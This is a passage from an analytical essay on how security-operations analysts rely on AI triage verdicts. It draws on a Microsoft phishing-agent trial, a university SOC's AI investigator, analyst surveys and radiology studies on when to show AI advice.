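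In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes analysts never open emails the agent has cleared, since the product closes them without showing them to anyone. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 12% of emails are malicious, as in the original sample. If 20% are malicious and the agent makes errors at the rate planted in the trial, the figure falls to 3.1 times.

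Most of the gain comes from skipping harmless emails. Under the first set of assumptions, every email an analyst opens is malicious, whereas only 12% would be if she opened them all. Each email she opens is therefore about 8.5 times as likely to be malicious, whether or not she sees a verdict. The saving shrinks as attacks become more common, because there are fewer harmless emails to skip.

To separate the two effects, Bono applied the same assumption to the order-only group, which had seen no verdicts. He attributes 83% of the gain to opening only flagged emails and 17% to knowing the agent's verdicts and reasons. The verdicts' share varies between 13% and 22%, depending on the assumed accuracy and the number of attacks. If these shares refer to the increase over the control group, a short list without verdicts would raise the rate to about 5.6 times the control group's, and adding verdicts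 would raise it to 6.5 times. A SOC could therefore get most of the measured speed gain without showing analysts the verdicts.

The gains in accuracy depend on the same assumptions. With an agent that makes no mistakes, precision rose from 42% to 100%. This was inevitable, because analysts who open only flagged emails cannot raise a false alarm if none of those emails is harmless. With the planted errors, precision was 88%.

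More worryingly, recall was 70% with the planted errors, compared with 79% in the control group. The agent flagged 80% of malicious emails and analysts recognised 88% of those, which gives the 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.497). He concludes that the faster work did not reduce protection.

But a non-significant result does not show that two groups are equal. A difference of 4 points with that *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8. Bono had asked whether recall would stay within 3 points of manual work, and the trial was too small to answer that.

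The adjustment is also puzzling because it changed the result by five points, while the difference in experience between the groups would explain only about one. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, and they made up 31% of the control group but only 20% of the verdict group.

Bono also reports that the verdict group spent 53% longer than the control group on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. It spent less time on each harmless one, 1.8 minutes compared with 2.4. The total times, 50.5 minutes for the verdict group and 56.9 for the control group, did not clearly differ. Bono labels the per-email times as seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. Read that way, the verdict group's 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails would take 50 minutes, close to its reported total.

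Bono takes the extra time on malicious emails as a sign that analysts used the verdicts to direct their attention. The order of the emails could also explain the extra time, because the verdict group saw most of its malicious emails among the first five, while it was still getting used to the task, and the control group saw them throughout the session. The order-only group saw the emails in the same order as the verdict group but without verdicts, so its times could show which explanation is right, but Bono does not report them.

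### Wrong benign verdicts and wrong malicious verdicts

Bono measured the effect of the verdicts by comparing how often each group's answers matched them. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its match rate shows how often analysts would have reached the same answers without them.

| Agent's verdict | Control: same answer | Verdict group: same answer | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
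| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
| Benign, correct | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw benign verdicts raised far fewer false alarms about harmless emails, but they missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono made the planted errors from the same small set of malicious emails, so they were not unusually hard to spot. The control group missed a similar share (18%) of the malicious emails that the agent had flagged correctly.

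Wrong malicious verdicts had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts were not simply approving the agent's malicious verdicts, and they did reject nearly half of the wrong ones. But each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, so the percentages correspond to errors by about 26 of 56 analysts against 9 of 52 for wrong benign verdicts, and 30 of 56 against 25 of 52 for wrong malicious ones. The figures for wrong malicious verdicts are compatible with an increase in the error rate of more than 20 points. The two effects differ by 24 points, with a margin of error of about 25, so the trial gives only moderate evidence that wrong benign verdicts mislead analysts more than wrong malicious ones.

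The agent's explanations may have contributed. In an example in the paper's appendix, the agent cleared a marketing email, noting that the sender was a first-time contact with a domain of unknown reputation but that these facts alone do not indicate an attack. An analyst who notices the same warning signs will see that the agent has already discounted them. Bono does not report how many analysts opened the explanations, and no group saw verdicts without explanations.

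Other differences between the groups may also matter. The verdict group knew that only one cleared email in twenty was malicious, while the control group had to guess how common attacks were. The verdict group also saw the cleared emails after the flagged ones, and a long run of harmless emails might make anyone less suspicious. Comparison with the order-only group would again help, but Bono gives no separate accuracy figures for it. The increase from 17% to 46% is therefore the combined effect of the verdicts, the explanations, the stated accuracy and the order.

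### What the payments rewarded

Accepting a wrong verdict can still be a sensible decision if the verdict is usually right. To test this, suppose an analyst thinks an email has probability *p* of being malicious. She can expect

- 4 × *p* points if she answers "malicious"
- 1 × (1 − *p*) points if she answers "not malicious".

The first is larger when *p* is above 20%. In the trial, 20% of all emails were malicious, so an analyst who knew this and had no AI should have answered "malicious" whenever the evidence leaned even slightly that way.

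A cleared email starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and has to reach 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, meaning how many times more likely that evidence is for a malicious email than for a harmless one. The strength she needs is

(1/4) ÷ (1/19) = 4.75

So a cleared email needs evidence 4.75 times as strong as an email that starts at 20%.

Analysts in the control group answered "malicious" for 83% of the malicious emails in the cleared set and 35% of the harmless ones. Their suspicion was therefore 2.4 times as likely for a malicious email, which raises the chance that the email was malicious from 5% to only about 11%. An analyst in the verdict group with an equally strong suspicion should still have answered "not malicious". To answer "malicious", she needed stronger evidence, such as a link to a fake login page.

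The reported percentages also give each group's average points, which can be compared with the score of someone who copied every verdict without opening a single folder:

| | Flagged emails (maximum 17) | Cleared emails (maximum 23) | Total (maximum 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 13.6 | 15.7 | 29.3 |
| Verdict group | 14.5 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| Copying every verdict | 16.0 | 19.0 | 35.0 |

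Copying the agent's verdicts would have scored above both groups' averages and taken almost no time. An analyst who clicked through too quickly risked being paid only $15 for not working in good faith. Still, judged by points, the verdict group relied on the agent slightly too little.

These analysts lost most of those points on flagged emails. A flagged email starts with an 80% chance of being malicious, so analysts need evidence of harmlessness with a strength of 16 before rejecting the verdict would raise their expected score. An analyst who cared only about points would therefore have accepted malicious verdicts more readily than benign ones. The analysts rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts and 46% of the wrong ones. Sensible reliance on the AI can explain why they accepted so many benign verdicts, but not why malicious verdicts changed their answers so little.

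Which group did better also depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. On the cleared emails, the verdict group raised about four fewer false alarms per queue than the control group but missed 0.29 more attacks on average. The control group's behaviour would have been better if one miss did more harm than about 14 false alarms. That may well be true in a real SOC, where checking a harmless email takes a few minutes and a stolen password can lead to a serious intrusion. Accepting benign verdicts as often as the verdict group did could therefore be too trusting at work, even if it was sensible in the trial.

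### Did analysts become worse at recognising phishing?

An analyst may miss more attacks because she has become worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, or because she now wants stronger evidence before she calls an email malicious. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these explanations.

The theory assumes that each email seems suspicious to the analyst to some degree. Malicious emails seem more suspicious on average than legitimate ones, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If *d′* is zero, the analyst cannot tell malicious emails from legitimate ones. The *threshold*, written *c*, is how suspicious an email must seem before she answers "malicious". It is zero halfway between the two averages, negative below that point and positive above it. The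 lower her threshold, the more readily she calls emails malicious.

Write *H* for the share of malicious emails that analysts call malicious and *F* for the share of harmless emails that they call malicious. The formulas, which Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, also use, are

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

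The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the emails that the agent had cleared, the trial's figures give:

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Verdict group | 54% | 14% | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling the emails apart, but the verdict group needed much stronger evidence before disagreeing with the agent. This suggests that most of these analysts were still examining the emails. If they had accepted 60% of the benign verdicts unread and judged the rest like the control group, that would explain the observed drop in *F* from 35% to 14%, but *H* would have dropped to 33%. *H* dropped only to 54%, so the analysts were more likely to keep a justified suspicion than a mistaken one.

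The verdict group also moved its threshold less than the payments warranted. With a *d′* of 1.2, the threshold that earns the most points on cleared emails is ln(4.75)/1.2, or about 1.3. An analyst using that threshold would have missed about three quarters of the malicious emails the agent had cleared, whereas the verdict group missed 46%.

These calculations are approximate. Each analyst judged only one malicious email that the agent had cleared, so the difference in *d′* has a margin of error of at least 0.5 and could hide a loss of sensitivity. The change in *c*, about 0.8, is much clearer. The calculations also assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of email, and they treat all the analysts in a group as one person, although some were surely more cautious than others.

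Research on medical images appears to point the other way. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, sensitivity was highest when the computer's advice was correct, lower without advice and lowest when the advice was wrong. Microsoft's data show the same pattern if the emails are grouped by whether the agent was right. On emails with a wrong verdict, the control group's *d′* is 1.0 and the verdict group's is zero, because the verdict group called 54% of both the malicious and the harmless emails malicious. A low *d′* on wrong advice does not prove that people have lost their skill or stopped examining the evidence, because the same result appears when analysts raise their threshold for calling an email malicious if the agent cleared it and keep a low threshold if the agent flagged it.

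### Using good and bad advice

Over all 25 emails, *d′* is about 1.3 for the control group, 1.9 for the verdict group and 2.5 for the agent alone. The agent's advice made the analysts more accurate, but not as accurate as the agent.

Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar shortfall among 80 students who sorted simulated factory products as intact or faulty. The students first worked alone and then with an automated aid. Half had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had one that was worse. In each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

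| Aid | Students alone | Aid alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse than the students | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The figures are values of *d′*. Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than they had alone. With or without feedback, students with the worse aid did worse than they had alone, because they still gave its advice some weight.

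Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat working with an aid as teamwork, and feel they should both use its help and contribute something themselves. This would explain why people underuse a good aid and overuse a bad one. It also fits the analysts who checked the agent's malicious verdicts more than the payments justified.

For a SOC, the worse aid is the bigger concern. Microsoft's verdict group behaved fairly sensibly with an agent that was more accurate than they were, but Bono did not test a poor agent. The students relied less on the poor aid, but still too much. Analysts may likewise give too much weight to an inaccurate agent, especially if nobody tells them how accurate it is.

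### When does reliance count as bias?

Whether the verdict group showed bias depends partly on the definition of bias. Under the usual definition, described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. The verdict group did both, accepting 46% of the wrong benign verdicts and rejecting 14% of the correct ones.

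This definition judges a decision by its outcome. An analyst who accepts verdicts that are right 95% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong one, however carefully she reasons. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead measure how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. She over-relies if she does so more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information and payoffs would.

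Guo and colleagues also split the resulting loss into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. An analyst who accepts the right number of verdicts can still lose points by rejecting correct ones and accepting wrong ones.

Their method needs each analyst's own answer before she sees the AI's, which Bono did not collect, but the control group can serve as a rough substitute. Its analysts never saw the AI's verdicts, and their own answers differed from about 7.5 of the 20 benign verdicts on average. The verdict group rejected about 3.2. If the verdict group would otherwise have disagreed as often as the control group, it deferred to the AI in about 57% of the disagreements. A rational analyst who knew only that her own ordinary suspicion conflicted with the AI's verdict would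 have deferred every time, because the chance of an attack was still only 11%. By this measure too, the verdict group did not over-rely on the AI under the trial's payments.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, treat over-reliance as a cognitive bias. They list four conditions meant to limit it when a SOC adopts automation: automating suitable tasks, automating suitable processes, assessing how well the automation performs, and training analysts in how it works. The last two affect whether reliance can be rational, because an analyst who doesn't know how often a tool is wrong cannot work out how much evidence she needs to overrule it.

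The review *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* recommends telling analysts how reliable a tool has been and giving them its confidence level for each recommendation. Bono told the verdict group how reliable the tool had been but didn't give them confidence levels. The review also treats missed attacks as unacceptable for a SOC. If that is right, four points for finding an attack is far too few, and the case for accepting the benign verdicts is much weaker.

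Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias by how a person treats evidence that contradicts the machine. In the *weak* form, which they compare to negligence, she never consults evidence that she could easily have checked. In the *strong* form, she knows about the evidence but follows the machine anyway, trusting it more than she should and failing in her duty to use her own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues would not necessarily call a mistake automation bias if the person had an unreasonable amount of work.

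The folders in Microsoft's trial did contain contradicting evidence, since the control group recognised 83% of the malicious emails the agent had cleared. Bono did not record which files analysts opened, so either form is possible. But an analyst might have read the evidence, found it only mildly suspicious and deferred to a verdict she knew was right 95% of the time. She would not obviously have been trusting the agent too much. The calculations suggest that many of the extra misses could have come from such decisions.

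### From planted errors to a working SOC

Real AI mistakes probably differ from the planted ones. Bono changed verdicts on emails that the agent had judged correctly, so those emails may have been fairly easy to judge. An agent is more likely to miss a cleverly disguised email, which analysts without AI may also miss. On emails that an agent really gets wrong, analysts without AI could therefore miss more than the control group's 17%, and a wrong verdict could add more or less harm than it did in the trial.

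Attacks would usually be much rarer too, which makes it harder to justify overruling the AI. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, one of the 9,891 cleared alerts was a real attack. Under the trial's payments, an analyst would need evidence of strength about 2,500, compared with 4.75 in the trial, before she could expect to earn more points by calling a cleared alert malicious. An analyst who tries only to maximise her points would therefore almost never disagree with a benign verdict.

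The conditions also differed from those in a working SOC. The analysts came from outside Microsoft and used the agent for a single session, so the trial cannot show whether people check less after months of correct verdicts. They had no local knowledge of the company and saw only saved copies of the emails, whereas a SOC analyst could ask the recipient whether she was expecting an invoice.

Bono excluded 13 participants who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Four were in the control group, six in the order-only group and three in the verdict group. This rule could slightly favour the control group, because it could have removed careless analysts from that group and the order-only group but would have kept them in the verdict group. An analyst there who copied every verdict would have judged 23 of the 25 emails correctly. Bono reports that the exclusions did not change the overall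 findings.

Microsoft sells the agent, and no independent team has yet repeated the trial. Another vendor, Dropzone AI, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which compares analysts' work on simulated investigations with and without a Dropzone AI product. Dropzone AI says that the study randomly assigned 148 security professionals.

Microsoft has renamed its agent the Security Alert Triage Agent and is previewing its use beyond email, on some alerts about user accounts and cloud services. In describing the agent, the company mentions improvements measured in controlled evaluations, but Bono's trial tested only phishing emails. An email contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, such as the sender's address and the links. The alert about the 02:40 sign-in contains far less, so an analyst who immediately accepts a benign verdict has seen almost none of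 the evidence.

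## What do analysts do with AI assessments in live operations?

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the best record so far of an AI investigator in daily use. It compares the AI's draft reports on 108 alerts with the final reports filed by six analysts at a university SOC. The analysts kept most of the AI's evidence but overruled many of its conclusions. Nobody independently checked who was right, so the study doesn't show whether the analysts used the AI's work well.

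### A university SOC and its AI investigator

The researchers, most of them from the University of South Florida, spent about fourteen months in the SOC. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as first-tier analysts and built an AI agent, the Companion, to do the repetitive parts of the job. Most of the SOC's analysts are students, who work 10 to 20 hours a week and stay for one to two years.

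An analyst starts by giving the Companion the number of a ticket, which is the SOC's record of an alert. The Companion then typically

1. looks up outside addresses in services that track malicious sites and files
2. searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with them
3. finds out which device that was and who owns it
4. drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action.

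The Companion can read the SOC's systems but cannot change them or close a ticket. The analyst can follow each search, ask questions or start again. She then files a closing report under her own name, using as much of the draft as she likes. For most of the study, the Companion used GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model small enough to run on a single computer inside the SOC. A larger model might have made different mistakes.

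Other analysts could use the Companion for the last four months. The 108 tickets date from 29 April to 31 July 2026. The SOC's managers gave access only to experienced analysts, to reduce the risk that someone would overlook a mistake in a draft. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the tickets, so the results mostly reflect the habits of three people.

### Screenshots of the source pages

The analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It gave its search results as text, and they were unwilling to rely on text that a language model might have made up. One insisted on repeating every search by hand, so the tool saved no time.

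The researchers then added a program that opens the web page behind each search and puts a screenshot of it in the draft. The language model handles only text, so it cannot fake the image. Analysts were already attaching such screenshots to their own reports. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots in 95 of 105 tickets. In the last four weeks of the usage record, they used the Companion for 48% of the SOC's tickets.

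Banstola and colleagues also scored how much of each draft's wording survived in the closing report. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines. The median score was 50% before the screenshots and 96.7% afterwards. But only three tickets preceded the change, the researchers also revised the Companion's instructions during the study, and analysts had more time to get used to the Companion, so the comparison cannot show that the screenshots caused the increase. Even if they did, analysts may have valued them partly because they needed the images for their reports anyway.

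### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They agreed with its verdict in 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). The verdicts and recommendations break down as follows:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Recommendation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
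| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| All (108) | 71 | 13 | 24 | 34 |

The overall percentages combine two very different groups of tickets. Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which came with no action to reject. On the other 70 tickets, they agreed with 34 verdicts and kept 36 recommendations, about half in each case.

Analysts who removed a recommendation usually still kept most of the draft's wording, with a median score of 94.2%, compared with 97.2% when they kept the recommendation. Typically, they filed the Companion's evidence and analysis and cut the last few sentences. The gap between 91% and 69% therefore shows that using the AI's evidence and accepting its advice are separate decisions. The researchers had intended this division of work. Some removals did not reflect disagreement. In two of the malicious cases, the action was unnecessary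 because someone had already disabled the account or the network had already dropped the traffic.

In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. These are probably the same 26 alerts that moved from uncertain to benign. Some of the deletions may have been good editing, because an analyst who knows the answer has no reason to repeat the AI's doubts. But a colleague who later reads the closing report cannot see that the evidence alone did not settle the question. The SOC's managers could not check the Companion's logs either, because only the research team had access to them.

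### When an analyst knows what is normal

Fifteen of those 26 alerts came from the same detection rule, which fires when a machine connects to the kind of web address that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives users of its free tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. Developers use tunnels to show others unfinished work, and attackers use them to control machines they have broken into. Both get the same kind of address, four ordinary words followed by "trycloudflare.com".

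The Companion labelled these alerts uncertain, which was reasonable given the information it had. The analysts knew that students at this university run their own devices and that a student opening a tunnel is not unusual. Banstola and colleagues point out that the deciding fact was this base rate, which none of the Companion's tools could look up.

This kind of knowledge is valuable but can be wrong. If one in 1,000 tunnel alerts on the network came from an attacker, closing 15 of them would carry a 1.5% chance of missing an attack. If the rate were one in 50, the chance would be 26%. An analyst who remembers 50 harmless tunnels can't tell these two rates apart with much confidence. She is also relying on the earlier investigations having been right that those tunnels were harmless.

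That tunnels are common is an explanation that fits one from a student's laptop but not one from the payroll server, so an analyst also needs to know which machine opened the tunnel. The Companion's device search can often identify the machine. On 12 tickets where the Companion's tools had failed to identify a device, a user or the content of the traffic, analysts added the missing information by hand.

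Some of the local knowledge that analysts typed into the Companion was too broad. One entry was that nothing under the university's own web domain was malicious. That is usually true, but it would be false if an attacker took over one of the university's servers.

### The seven direct conflicts

In seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The opposite never happened.

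Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven a clear error by the Companion. A Windows computer had contacted a public website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some data-stealing malware uses such sites, so a rule triggered an alert, which linked to a known sample of that malware as background reading. The Companion reported the sample as if it were on the computer, although it had found no matching activity there. It also looked up the sample on VirusTotal. A genuine screenshot of that page would have proved that the Companion ran the search, but not that the search was relevant.

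The researchers regard the other six conflicts as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched known attack patterns. The traffic came from addresses at large cloud companies that no reputation service had flagged. The Companion labelled the traffic malicious because it matched the patterns, and the analysts closed the alerts because the firewall had stopped it. Both could be right, since a blocked attack is still an attack but may need no response. Some of these conflicts may therefore have been about the meaning of "benign" rather than what had happened.

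### Does overruling the AI show vigilance?

Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. Their records do rule out the simplest form of overtrust, in which analysts sign whatever the AI drafts. Analysts changed 36 of the 108 verdicts. In 51 tickets, they added at least one screenshot of their own, which suggests they had looked something up themselves. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from. The Companion had invented it, although it looked just like the real results.

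The direction of the changes is less reassuring, since 34 of the 36 changed verdicts became less severe and two became more severe. Analysts who knew their network well would produce this pattern, because most alerts are harmless and the Companion often rated alerts too severely. But analysts in the habit of closing alerts would produce it too, and a benign verdict also spares them further work.

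The benign drafts matter most, because a mistake there would let an attack through unless the analyst caught it. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. At the university, analysts changed none of the 38 benign verdicts, and we can't tell from the closing reports whether all 38 were right or the analysts missed some errors. If the Companion's benign verdicts were wrong as often as those in the trial (5%), about two of the 38 would have been wrong.

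To settle the matter, other analysts would have to investigate the same alerts without seeing the drafts or the closing reports. Banstola and colleagues suggest something similar as a next step. Such a study would need many more tickets, because even if the new analysts checked the 33 alerts that the first analysts had changed to benign and found no attacks, the true share of attacks among such alerts could still be as high as about 9%.

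Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and they may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. They were probably more careful than usual because they were experienced, the researchers had told them to treat the output only as support, and they were using an unofficial tool at their own risk. But near the end, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts may become less careful once their SOC approves such a tool and they get used to it.

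An analyst can also overrule the AI and still be anchored by its investigation. Suppose the Companion investigates alert 5 from the invented intrusion, the scheduled task on the payroll server. It checks the task, the owner of the backup account and other recent alerts on the server, and calls the alert uncertain. The analyst knows that backup programs schedule tasks every night, so she removes the uncertain verdict, keeps the evidence and closes the alert as benign. This is recorded as a disagreement with the AI. But she looked only at what the Companion had checked, so neither of them searched the remote-access gateway's logs, which might have shown the thief's login.

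Analysts' reuse of the draft's text fits this worry. When they changed a verdict from or to "uncertain", they kept a median of 96.4% of the draft's wording, almost as much as when they agreed with it (97.4%). The median was lower only in the seven direct conflicts, at 67.9%. Analysts who reused the text may still have checked other logs without mentioning them. But on 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent the Companion no message after the opening request, and analysts asked it to search more widely on only two.

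Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions, including the order of its searches and when to drop a line of inquiry. They kept a median of 98.2% of the draft's wording on the 55 tickets where they used their own instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 tickets with the original ones. Much of this difference may come from layout, because the figure was 94.2% for a revised default that changed only the layout. But if an analyst writes her own routine into the instructions, the AI may skip the same logs she usually skips, and its draft will still look complete to her.

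### Asking for help on demand

The Companion investigates a whole alert before the analyst has formed a view. Analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, used AI in almost the opposite way. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts there sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model was on a separate web page and had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, so analysts had to choose an alert, find something they didn't understand and decide what to ask before consulting it.

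About 31% of the queries concerned commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. These queries typically included a command and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, often with a request as short as "make this better", and 11% concerned code and scripts. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, three quarters had only two or three.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to make sense of evidence and made the important decisions themselves. The set-up probably contributed to this result. GPT-4 had no access to the alert or the logs, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so it had little basis for a verdict. The study can't show whether the same analysts would have ignored a verdict that appeared on their screens automatically.

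An explanation can also influence an analyst's verdict without stating one. GPT-4's answers about commands often included the command's likely purpose, suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who asks only what the command in alert 5 does, and is told that it "schedules a routine backup", has also received an assessment. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who requested a route accepted it as often as those who received one automatically. Singh and colleagues did not systematically check GPT-4's answers or link them to the analysts' verdicts, so they could not measure any such influence.

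An advantage of the on-demand design is that the analyst has already looked at some of the evidence when she asks the AI a question, and the question covers only a small part of the case. If the AI misreads one command, she still has the rest of her investigation to correct it. However, she has to do the searching herself.

Analysts at eSentire also used the model voluntarily, and their use was as uneven as at the university. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly. The number of active analysts still grew from 4 in the first month to 25 in February 2024, so many evidently found it useful.

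### What analysts say

Surveys reach many more analysts than field studies, but they measure opinions and intentions. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, asked 720 analysts how people and automation should divide the work at two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be done entirely by people or fully automated, and showed little desire for a mix.

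Both field studies observed this kind of shared work. Volunteers may like it more than other analysts do, or people may dislike the idea more than the practice. The university's records also slightly resemble the survey results, in that analysts tended to keep a draft almost whole or replace much of it. They kept at least 95% of the wording in 59 tickets, less than 75% in 28, and an amount in between in only 21.

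Most of the 25 SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The analysts at the university, however, let an AI do at least part of the analysis, gathering and interpreting the evidence. They worked in a different place from the practitioners in the paper and had chosen to use the AI, so this doesn't prove that practitioners act against their stated views. But writing a report is hard to separate from analysing an incident when the draft report contains the analysis.

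Analysts are also confident that they would notice an AI's mistakes. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 92% of respondents to the vendor Swimlane's survey were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete recommendation, but the survey did not test whether they could. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with the trial's miss rates, although different people took part in the trial. TechCentral.ie reports that about one in five respondents to the same survey named over-reliance on AI as their biggest worry. People may well think of over-reliance as a problem for their colleagues.

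It helps to compare analysts' claims about saved time with their measured times. Three analysts at the university said the Companion saved them time. One had estimated 15 minutes for a usual ticket by hand and had a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion. Another had estimated 10 to 20 minutes and took 9.9. The third had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and took 20.6, which does not clearly support the claim. The measured times are too long because they include interruptions, but nobody timed any analyst working without the Companion.

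In Swimlane's survey, 62% said that AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said that it was limiting them. Job satisfaction had risen for 92% of the first group and 91% of the second, so a manager can't tell from job satisfaction whether analysts are still learning. Swimlane's chief executive, Cody Cornell, told Muncaster that analysts have learned the fundamentals partly by doing the routine work that AI now does.

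The tunnel alerts illustrate this worry. The analysts who recognised a student's tunnel had all spent at least six months in the SOC, mostly investigating alerts by hand, before they could use the Companion. They will leave within a year or two, and their successors may have the Companion from the first day. A new analyst who has never investigated a tunnel would have little basis for overruling the AI when it labels one uncertain, and even less for doubting it when it labels one benign.

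## When should the analyst see the AI's assessment?

A new analyst would have better grounds for doubting an AI verdict if she had looked at the evidence before she saw it. A SOC can arrange this without changing the AI, by changing when its assessment appears. In the invented mailbox case, four possible arrangements would probably lead her to start with different questions:

| Arrangement | What the analyst sees | Her likely first question |
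|---|---|---|
| Assessment first | The AI's title, explanation, verdict and suggested action, as soon as she opens the incident | Does the thief still have access to the mailbox? |
| Own view first | The alerts alone, then the AI's assessment once she has recorded a provisional verdict | What was the thief trying to get? |
| On request | The alerts, and the AI's assessment if she asks for it | Why would someone open 400 files in ten minutes? (typed to the AI) |
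| Verdict hidden | The alerts, in an order the AI has chosen, but never its verdict or reasons | Is this an attack, or an employee working abroad? |

These questions are guesses, since nobody has tested the case on real analysts. Changing when the analyst sees the AI's assessment can affect how she interprets the four alerts on her screen, but no arrangement adds alert 5 to them. She still has to search for it herself, and asking what the thief wanted could lead her to it.

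### Seeing the AI's answer before or after one's own

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists an AI's assessment from the start with showing it after they had formed their own view. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave its confidence in every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start. The other eight saw it only after completing their own answers for an image, and could then change those answers.

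| | AI first | Own view first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers | 91% | 90% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which experts seldom disagree.

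Radiologists who saw the AI first agreed with it more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly differed from the other group's. The AI alone was right 94% of the time. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers that conflicted with its flags. Answering first therefore protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also lost most of the benefit of its correct advice. They may also have been less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For findings they reported but the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the other group.

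Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on an image. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the similar group averages don't prove that answering first adds no time. The radiologists who answered first felt that the AI slowed them down, rating it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the other group. The gap in how useful the two groups found the AI grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to as much as 30 on the last five. Analysts who have to answer first might therefore like the AI even less after months of use.

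Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) revised their first answers more readily than the radiologists did. They made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and time pressure seemed to increase its influence. Some of the difference from the radiologists may arise because an estimate can be partly adjusted, whereas a yes-or-no answer can only be kept or reversed. A SOC that asks analysts for a provisional risk score might therefore see more revision than one that asks for a verdict, including revision towards wrong AI scores.

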